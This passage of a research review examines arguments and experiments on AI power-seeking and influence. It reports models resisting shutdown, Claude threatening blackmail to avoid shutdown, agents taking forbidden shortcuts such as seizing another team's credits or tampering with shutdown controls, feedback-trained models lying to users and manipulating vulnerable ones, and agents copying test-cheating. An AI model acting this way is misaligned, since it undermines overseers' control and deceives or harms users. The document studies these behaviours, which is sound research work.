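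Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the modeller counts outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so one could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep forever and being off. If so, the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it.

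Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations the agent encountered. Under this assumption, training does not constrain the rewards in new situations, so the counting argument applies there. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that trained systems learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if none appeared in its training.

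The best reply is that a system can generalise in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's o3 learned in training to do whatever it predicted its grader would reward, even when that meant breaking a promise. This supports Carlsmith's concern about misaligned goals. But o3's unintended goal was closely related to how OpenAI had trained it, and researchers could test for it. We can better predict whether such a model would seek power by asking what a high score would require than by counting all possible goals.

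Another reply doesn't involve random goals. Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can affect whether someone presses its off button. Suppose a mail assistant expects to sort 100 more messages if it stays on and none if it is turned off. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, which the assistant could reduce to 10%. It can expect to sort 50 messages if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it interferes. Thornley proves that under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent the press. One condition is that the agent does not mind the act of interfering with the button.

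Thorstad responds that the result can change when a person asks the agent to shut down, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. If the assistant now thinks that continuing has a 2% chance of destroying 10,000 messages, the expected loss of 200 messages outweighs the benefit of sorting 100. The agent might also value doing as people ask. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

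This response works only if the assistant cares about destroyed messages or about its user's wishes, and takes the request seriously. Thornley's theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about agents with narrow, lasting goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce them.

### Which kinds of power most goals favour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general account of what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated utility function. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a high utility, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He then distinguishes three degrees of instrumental convergence, based on how likely this agent is to choose one situation over another:

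- Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the first situation as the second.
- It is strict if the agent is more likely to choose the first.
- It is absolute if the agent is practically certain to choose the first.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one version of a mail assistant can only archive messages, while another can archive or delete them. The second can do everything the first can and more, so it has more power. Tarsney proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent. It is not absolutely convergent, because an agent that never wants to delete anything would be equally happy with either version.

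Absolute convergence requires power that improves the agent's prospects whatever its goal. A large sum of money comes close, because it makes almost any plan more likely to succeed. Survival usually increases power too, since an agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing. So does free information, since an agent can always ignore it.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what such an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option allows the agent to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another allows it to raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The better option depends on what the agent wants:

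| What satisfies the agent | Chance of satisfaction if it rules out one outcome | Chance of satisfaction if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of getting its favourite. An observer who does not know which sort is more common cannot say which option a random agent is more likely to choose. This problem arises in most real choices, because they open some possibilities and close others.

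It is easier to predict whether an agent would seek power if near-absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted, so most agents would find such power tempting unless they already had very good prospects or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world where many people and AI systems limit each other's power, an attempt to gain more is riskier and may achieve less, so the thesis predicts less about what agents will do. The number of organisations that control advanced AI, and how easily one system could overpower the rest, therefore matter as much as the mathematics in predicting whether an agent would seek power.

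An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Similarly, an assistant that gains extra storage may deprive nobody of anything important. If it prevents its owner from changing its permissions, however, it gains power at the owner's expense.

### Gallow's doubts

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with randomly selected desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow finds that rational agents will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes a third bias from Gallow's paper, towards "choices which afford more choices later on". An agent may well choose against these biases, and Gallow does not think they amount to a general tendency to seek power. For example,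 disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

*The Veto Variable* replies that humans' ability to override an agent can be a disadvantage to it whatever its goal is. Like Thornley's theorem, this argument does not depend on how desires are distributed, so it avoids part of Gallow's criticism. But *The Veto Variable* concedes that the size of the effect is an open question. An agent might have a slight incentive to avoid human control but still accept it, because resisting is risky or because it also wants to cooperate.

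Gallow also warns that calling power useful is uninteresting if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice. Tarsney responds that even simple definitions can have substantial consequences. An agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power that could improve its prospects in every direction.

Whether an agent would try to preserve its goals is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If so, an agent could let people change its goals without being irrational.

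### From useful goals to catastrophe

Thorstad's main criticism is that arguments for instrumental convergence often fail to distinguish three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

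Thorstad's attitude to money illustrates the gap between these claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone seeks total control of the world. Establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require showing that AI agents lack the other values that restrain people.

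The usual reason to expect an agent to seek influence beyond its task is that alignment is difficult. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be very mild. An AI system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to take over the world.

Thorstad also thinks that some well-known examples of misalignment involve unusually primitive systems. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it replied that it would not, because its aim was to save lives efficiently without unnecessary harm. A program trained on a simple game may learn to collect keys when it should be opening chests, but Thorstad expects systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge to make fewer mistakes of this kind.

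GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do, because a model gives up nothing by saying the right thing in a conversation. A model can also understand what people want and still do something else, as o3 did when it broke its promise to be honest.

Carlsmith's argument may also require a weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He claims some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, which could be true even if most agents never do. If companies deploy millions of agents, a small proportion could be enough. Tarsney similarly notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be a serious concern. These replies lower the standard of proof, but they don't estimate how common dangerous agents will be or how many could succeed.

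### Experiments on shutdown

In the best-known experiment on self-preservation, as Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

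Nobody had told these models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message told them to, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers clarified that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models also resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt rather than the user's message. This is a practical problem because developers usually put their general rules in the system prompt.

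Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up the experiment by testing three models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared completely when they told the models how to comply, which was to request the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so the original behaviour looks more like persistence with an unfinished task than self-preservation. That motive is less alarming, but an operator who urgently needs to stop an agent may not have time to find the right wording.

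*The Law of Stop* also points out that a model's resistance takes effect only when a program executes its output. The developer of the harness therefore decides whether the model's commands can reach the controls that shut it down.

In another widely reported case from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can take harmful action to avoid shutdown without anyone suggesting it. But the scenario put the model under unusual pressure and gave it material for blackmail, so it is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work.

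### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested agents in less dramatic situations, using seven office and engineering tasks such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was about to run out, or finishing an analysis before a machine was due to be switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt did not mention. In the budget task, the agent could cut costs and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involved gaining extra access, interfering with shutdown controls, or leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

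The researchers ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the simulated workplace, so the results did not depend on what the models said about their reasons. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rate varied greatly between conditions:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
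|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| As baseline, but with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| As baseline, but with a vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

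Comparing useful and useless shortcuts tests instrumental convergence most directly, because the agents were allowed to take both. They took extra resources or access mainly when it helped with the task. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcut use from 1.9% to 17.6%. In 18 cases the shortcut was permitted, so 5.1% overstates how often the agents disobeyed.

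Models also differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In one version of the budget task, the official route still left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The models faced similar incentives, so these differences are consistent with training affecting how a model weighs its task against other people's rules.

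Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and judged that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting. The researchers found no direct evidence that the agents planned coherently against the user's interests. The agents sought resources and access to finish their assignments, which supports a modest version of Goal Pursuit but not the catastrophic one.

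Instructions helped here too, though they did not solve the problem. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Three interventions each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. The last changes the agent's working environment rather than appealing to its motives.

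The tasks were short, and a simulated workplace has no colleagues who might object and no consequences that last for years. Some models may also have suspected a test, although only 11 runs showed clear signs of this. An agent with a longer assignment would have more time to benefit from extra resources, so the low rates may not apply to work that lasts months.

### Whether more training increases the tendency

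If reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals more effectively, it might also make them more inclined to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The researchers gave 16 copies of a small version the same 76 scenarios on subjects such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning in favour of such behaviour.

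The rate was 25.0% after instruction training and 38.2% after further training on preferences between answers. It reached 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% in the final model. In a larger version, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. On this test, the reasoning that the thesis predicts became more common at first during reinforcement learning, then much less common.

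The size of the early rise is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model. The test also measures what a model writes about a scenario, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured what agents did.

The fall could be consistent with the results for o3, which followed its grader more closely as reinforcement learning went on, because the two studies measured different behaviors. A model could learn to pursue high scores on coding tasks while becoming less likely to argue for escaping shutdown. Whether it would seek power might then depend on whether power helped it get a higher score.

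## How systems change their surroundings without goals

A system can have a lot of influence without seeking any. Suppose a city's website forecasts each morning how many cars a minute will cross a bridge. Some drivers who see a high forecast take another route, so the forecast changes the traffic. The program that makes the forecast may only average recent traffic counts.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

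*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In performative prediction, the distribution of the data depends on the model in use, whereas forecasters usually assume it is fixed. The paper writes this distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings.

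They define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that result from using it:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is an observed outcome and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model was. A model θ\* is performatively stable if, on the data that result from using θ\*, no other model would have a lower average loss:

θ\* minimises E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ\*)

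Retraining a stable model on new data gives back the same model.

In the bridge example, let θ be the forecast in cars per minute, and suppose that the average traffic is 100 − 0.5θ. If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast for any set of counts is their average, so each retraining gives

new forecast = 100 − 0.5 × old forecast

If the website first forecasts 40 cars a minute, 80 cross the bridge, so the next forecast is 80. That higher forecast keeps more drivers away, and 60 cross. The following forecasts are 60, 70, 65 and 67.5, and they settle at 100/1.5, or about 67. The forecast is then right on average, so someone who checked only its accuracy would find no sign that it was affecting the traffic.

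Whether the forecasts settle with retraining depends on how strongly people react to them. If the average outcome is a + bθ, where θ is the forecast, the stable forecast is a/(1 − b). Each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b, so the forecasts settle if b is between −1 and 1. If b were −1, they would alternate between 40 and 60 forever, and if it were −1.5, the swings would grow.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version. Retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1, as in the bridge example. A stable forecast may not exist. For example, if every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast is above some threshold and uses it otherwise,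 the drivers' response makes every forecast wrong.

Developers can make retraining settle by changing the training method. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty for large predictions. With b at −1.5 and one size of penalty, the bridge forecasts settle at about 29 cars a minute, but 57 actually cross. The forecast that would be both stable and accurate is 40, and Hardt shows how to calculate it from the penalised forecasts.

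### Navigation apps

Route recommendations affect traffic in a similar way, because drivers can crowd the road that an app recommends. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of drivers who followed routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. When every driver followed the recommendations, traffic used up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did.

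In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when a minority of drivers followed the recommendations, but the benefit often shrank or disappeared when more drivers did. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. In Rome, Bing Maps raised emissions by as much as 9%. Even a TomTom service that takes fuel use into account showed a similar pattern, because it chooses a good route for each driver without coordinating them.

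*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's test of a small change to this design in ten US cities. Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments per city if another route took about as long. The company switched between the old and new versions from day to day. The new version changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips, but speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%. Across all the affected roads, including those that took the extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%. Neither version needed a goal about the city's traffic, since the engineers only changed how the program scored certain roads.

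### When steering people improves the score

Some predictions are easier to get right if they also change people. Suppose a video site forecasts the probability p that a visitor will finish a video, and gives videos with high forecasts a better place on the page. As a result, the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is exactly right. But a forecast of 0.83 has a lower performative risk. It is too high, since the true probability is then only 0.77, but it makes visitors' behaviour more predictable:

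| Forecast | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

These numbers are adapted from a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues. Simple retraining ends at 0.75 because it treats each batch of data as given, without comparing the audiences that different forecasts would produce. A method that tried several forecasts and kept the one with the lowest error would end at 0.83, and so would influence visitors more.

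*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning program learns to act on this kind of incentive. An incentive is present if changing the data would improve the program's performance. It is hidden if the program learns as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the program would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

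In one of their tests, a program makes two predictions at each step. Both targets average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other becomes less variable at the next step and therefore easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this effect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Copies that had made their later predictions easier did better and so were more likely to be kept. Programs trained this way often predicted one target less accurately, which made the other more predictable, although the researchers had not changed the measure of success.

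The same method caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests in a simulated news recommender. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each program between copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender simulation. An engineer who adopts a new training method to improve accuracy could therefore unknowingly reveal an incentive to influence users.

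Reinforcement learning can reveal the incentive more directly, because it rewards a recommender for the results of a series of recommendations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for changing users' preferences. The recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 when judged by users' final preferences, but −0.08 when judged by their initial ones. The recommender with the penalty scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. The unpenalised recommender had satisfied users largely by changing what they preferred, and a company that measured only current satisfaction would have chosen it. Initial preferences are not always the right standard, however, because people's tastes also change for good reasons.

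### Training on users' approval

Language models can learn to influence users in a similar way if developers train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

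In another setting, the simulated users described harmful habits to a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement of these habits, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who sampled conversations at random could easily miss this.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were cruder than real people and the model is now old, so the study provides little evidence of how common such behaviour is in current products. It does show that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. The model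 might pursue approval as a goal, or it might only have acquired habits that earn good ratings, but it misleads users in either case.

### How far conversations change people's minds

In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct a model to change someone's mind, so the goal is theirs. These experiments show how much influence a model could have if a company or campaign wanted it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK discuss policy with either an AI model or a human. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage depended on how much the models could write. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they did no better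 than debaters with extra coaching.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on attitudes remained a month later. Conversations can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after talking to a model. However, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on behaviour across models and types of conversation.

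AI persuasion may have much smaller effects in everyday use because few conversations offer a chance to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group received no persuasion.

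The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 with the open conversation. The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case, because after five weeks only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of users still never had such a conversation. When they paid people to discuss social media with a covertly biased chatbot, attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, so the covert approach could work once the topic came up.

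The study covers one policy, and a chatbot that millions of people consult could matter even if it changes few minds. People also often start the relevant conversation themselves by asking for advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models respond to such requests, using 220 questions that have no correct answer. The researchers first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they then posed as a user who already leaned one way and asked the same questions. When the user disagreed with the model's earlier choice, 46% of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view of its own.

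Pradhan and colleagues tested six models without instructing them to persuade. On public policy, three mostly followed the user's opinion, Grok 4.6 argued for its own, and two usually gave no verdict. All six could argue either side well when asked, so the researchers attribute the differences to training. They measured what the models wrote, not whether users changed their minds. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) provides some evidence that users do change their minds. In voice conversations about feminism, participants moved towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, even when the model had no instruction to persuade them.

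Small biases may also grow as people influence each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which 60% of users let an AI system with a slight bias on abortion rewrite their messages. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The shift was smaller when users were more stubborn, so the result depends on assumptions about people as well as the AI system.

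### Influence among AI systems

AI systems also affect each other, often through files and messages that people set up for other purposes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated.

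Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The record alone was enough to spread the behaviour, so no agent had to want the others to cheat.

The agents may have treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Acceptance also mattered when agents had no example to copy. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. But agents could learn how to cheat from the record, which may be why rejecting cheats gave only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them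 still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. But in a different experiment, where agents stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

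How agents responded to a cheat depended heavily on the model and the messages they received. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In teams using another model, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. All the tasks were programming problems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

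Agents can also make each other's work worse without breaking any rule. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served a whole group with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could send each other messages, but their users' requests competed for something limited. These were the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four environments, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

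| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth environment, agents placed group orders and bookings. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

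The causes varied. When the researchers raised the number of users sharing the AI budget from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the harness had not yet added the message to that agent's context.

The separate agents did better with added instructions or constraints. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call. The agents' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. For group orders, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of the Claude Opus 5 orders that had previously failed then succeeded. But each fix was specific to its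 environment, and when agents meet by chance, there may be nobody who can impose one.

A shared forecast can also make similar agents behave alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose repeatedly between two roads. A road took 20 + 80x minutes, where x was the share of agents on it, so an even split gave 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

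Groups of people who received the same message stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. The warning's effect also depended on how many agents received it. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all 20 received only the previous day's travel times. Replacing those times with the warning for 5 agents cut the average to 65 minutes, but replacing them for all 20 raised it to 95.

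### Influence from use and influence from design

Any system inevitably has some influence if people or other systems act on its output. This does not support the conceptual version of the inevitability claim, because a program that averages traffic counts has influence without having general intelligence or agency.

The size and direction of the influence depend heavily on design, as the design-dependence claim predicts. But permissions and human approval are only a small part of that design. The bridge forecaster is permitted only to publish a number, and an official who checked each forecast for accuracy would approve a stable one. Training methods, scoring rules, shared records and the wording of messages matter at least as much, and the people who choose them may not know that they are deciding how much influence a system will have. When Krueger and colleagues changed only how their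 programs learned, the programs began to change the data they were supposed to predict.

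## Why people hand decisions to AI systems

An engineer who adopts a new training method may give an AI system influence without knowing it. People also give AI systems influence deliberately, by letting them make decisions that a person used to make. According to the economic version of the inevitability claim, competition will push people to do this whether or not they want to, because anyone who keeps a person in charge of every step will fall behind.

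### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the time that the part that was sped up originally took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a person's review takes half the time, so p is 0.5. Making everything else ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and no speedup of everything else can more than double the pace. Gwern's example is a share-trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision.

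Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as an AI system gets faster. Suppose a mail assistant drafts 60 replies a day at a minute each, and its owner spends another minute checking each one. The job takes 120 minutes, and dropping the checks would halve that. If a new model drafts ten times as fast, the job takes 66 minutes with the checks and 6 without, so dropping them would make the job eleven times as fast.

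This calculation assumes that the owner checks every draft. An owner who checks one in ten spends 6 minutes checking, and the whole job takes 12 minutes. An owner who can tell which drafts need checking can therefore save most of the review time without giving up review. Saving time is also a reason to hand over decisions only when speed matters. A trading firm loses money if it reacts a fraction of a second late, but few customers mind whether an answer takes 6 minutes or 66.

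Gwern adds that having a person involved may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the players now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because every game has a clear result and a lost game harms nobody. A hospital could not test its appointments system by running it without staff and counting the failures.

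Once people have handed decisions to an AI system, they may find it hard to intervene. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before anyone could work out what had gone wrong and stop it. He argues that no firm in that business could stay profitable if it put many people between its programs and the market.

### Competition between firms and between states

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same pressure across the economy as AI systems get better at choosing investments, suppliers and staff. Companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage to those that give it up. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to follow rules on minimum wages, workplace safety and social security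 that have few equivalents for AI.

Expecting AI to take over decisions can speed up the handover. If a firm thinks AI will soon handle its purchasing, it has little reason to train new buyers, and young people have little reason to learn the trade. A few years later, the firm may have nobody left who can make those decisions.

Gwern sees similar pressure on armed forces. The US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and he cites signs that those it has are starting to approve decisions without really checking them. The Pentagon long insisted that a person would always make the final decision. By 2019, according to Gwern, it had begun to discuss in its papers autonomous weapons whose actions people could audit only afterwards. He expects the Pentagon to continue in this direction to stay ahead of Russia and China.

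Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but maintains that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how far adoption will go.

### What users of Claude Code do

The most detailed evidence on how far people go in handing decisions to AI systems comes from Anthropic, which sells AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions from two sources. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions. The other was the interface through which customers connect Claude models to their own software. There, researchers could examine only single tool calls (individual commands to outside programs), but across thousands of customers.

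In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. The longest turns got longer, as measured by the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds.

| Measure | Earlier, or with less experience | Later, or with more experience |
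|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

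Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic explains that beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. An interruption shows that somebody was watching, but the figures don't count the problems that went unnoticed in turns nobody interrupted.

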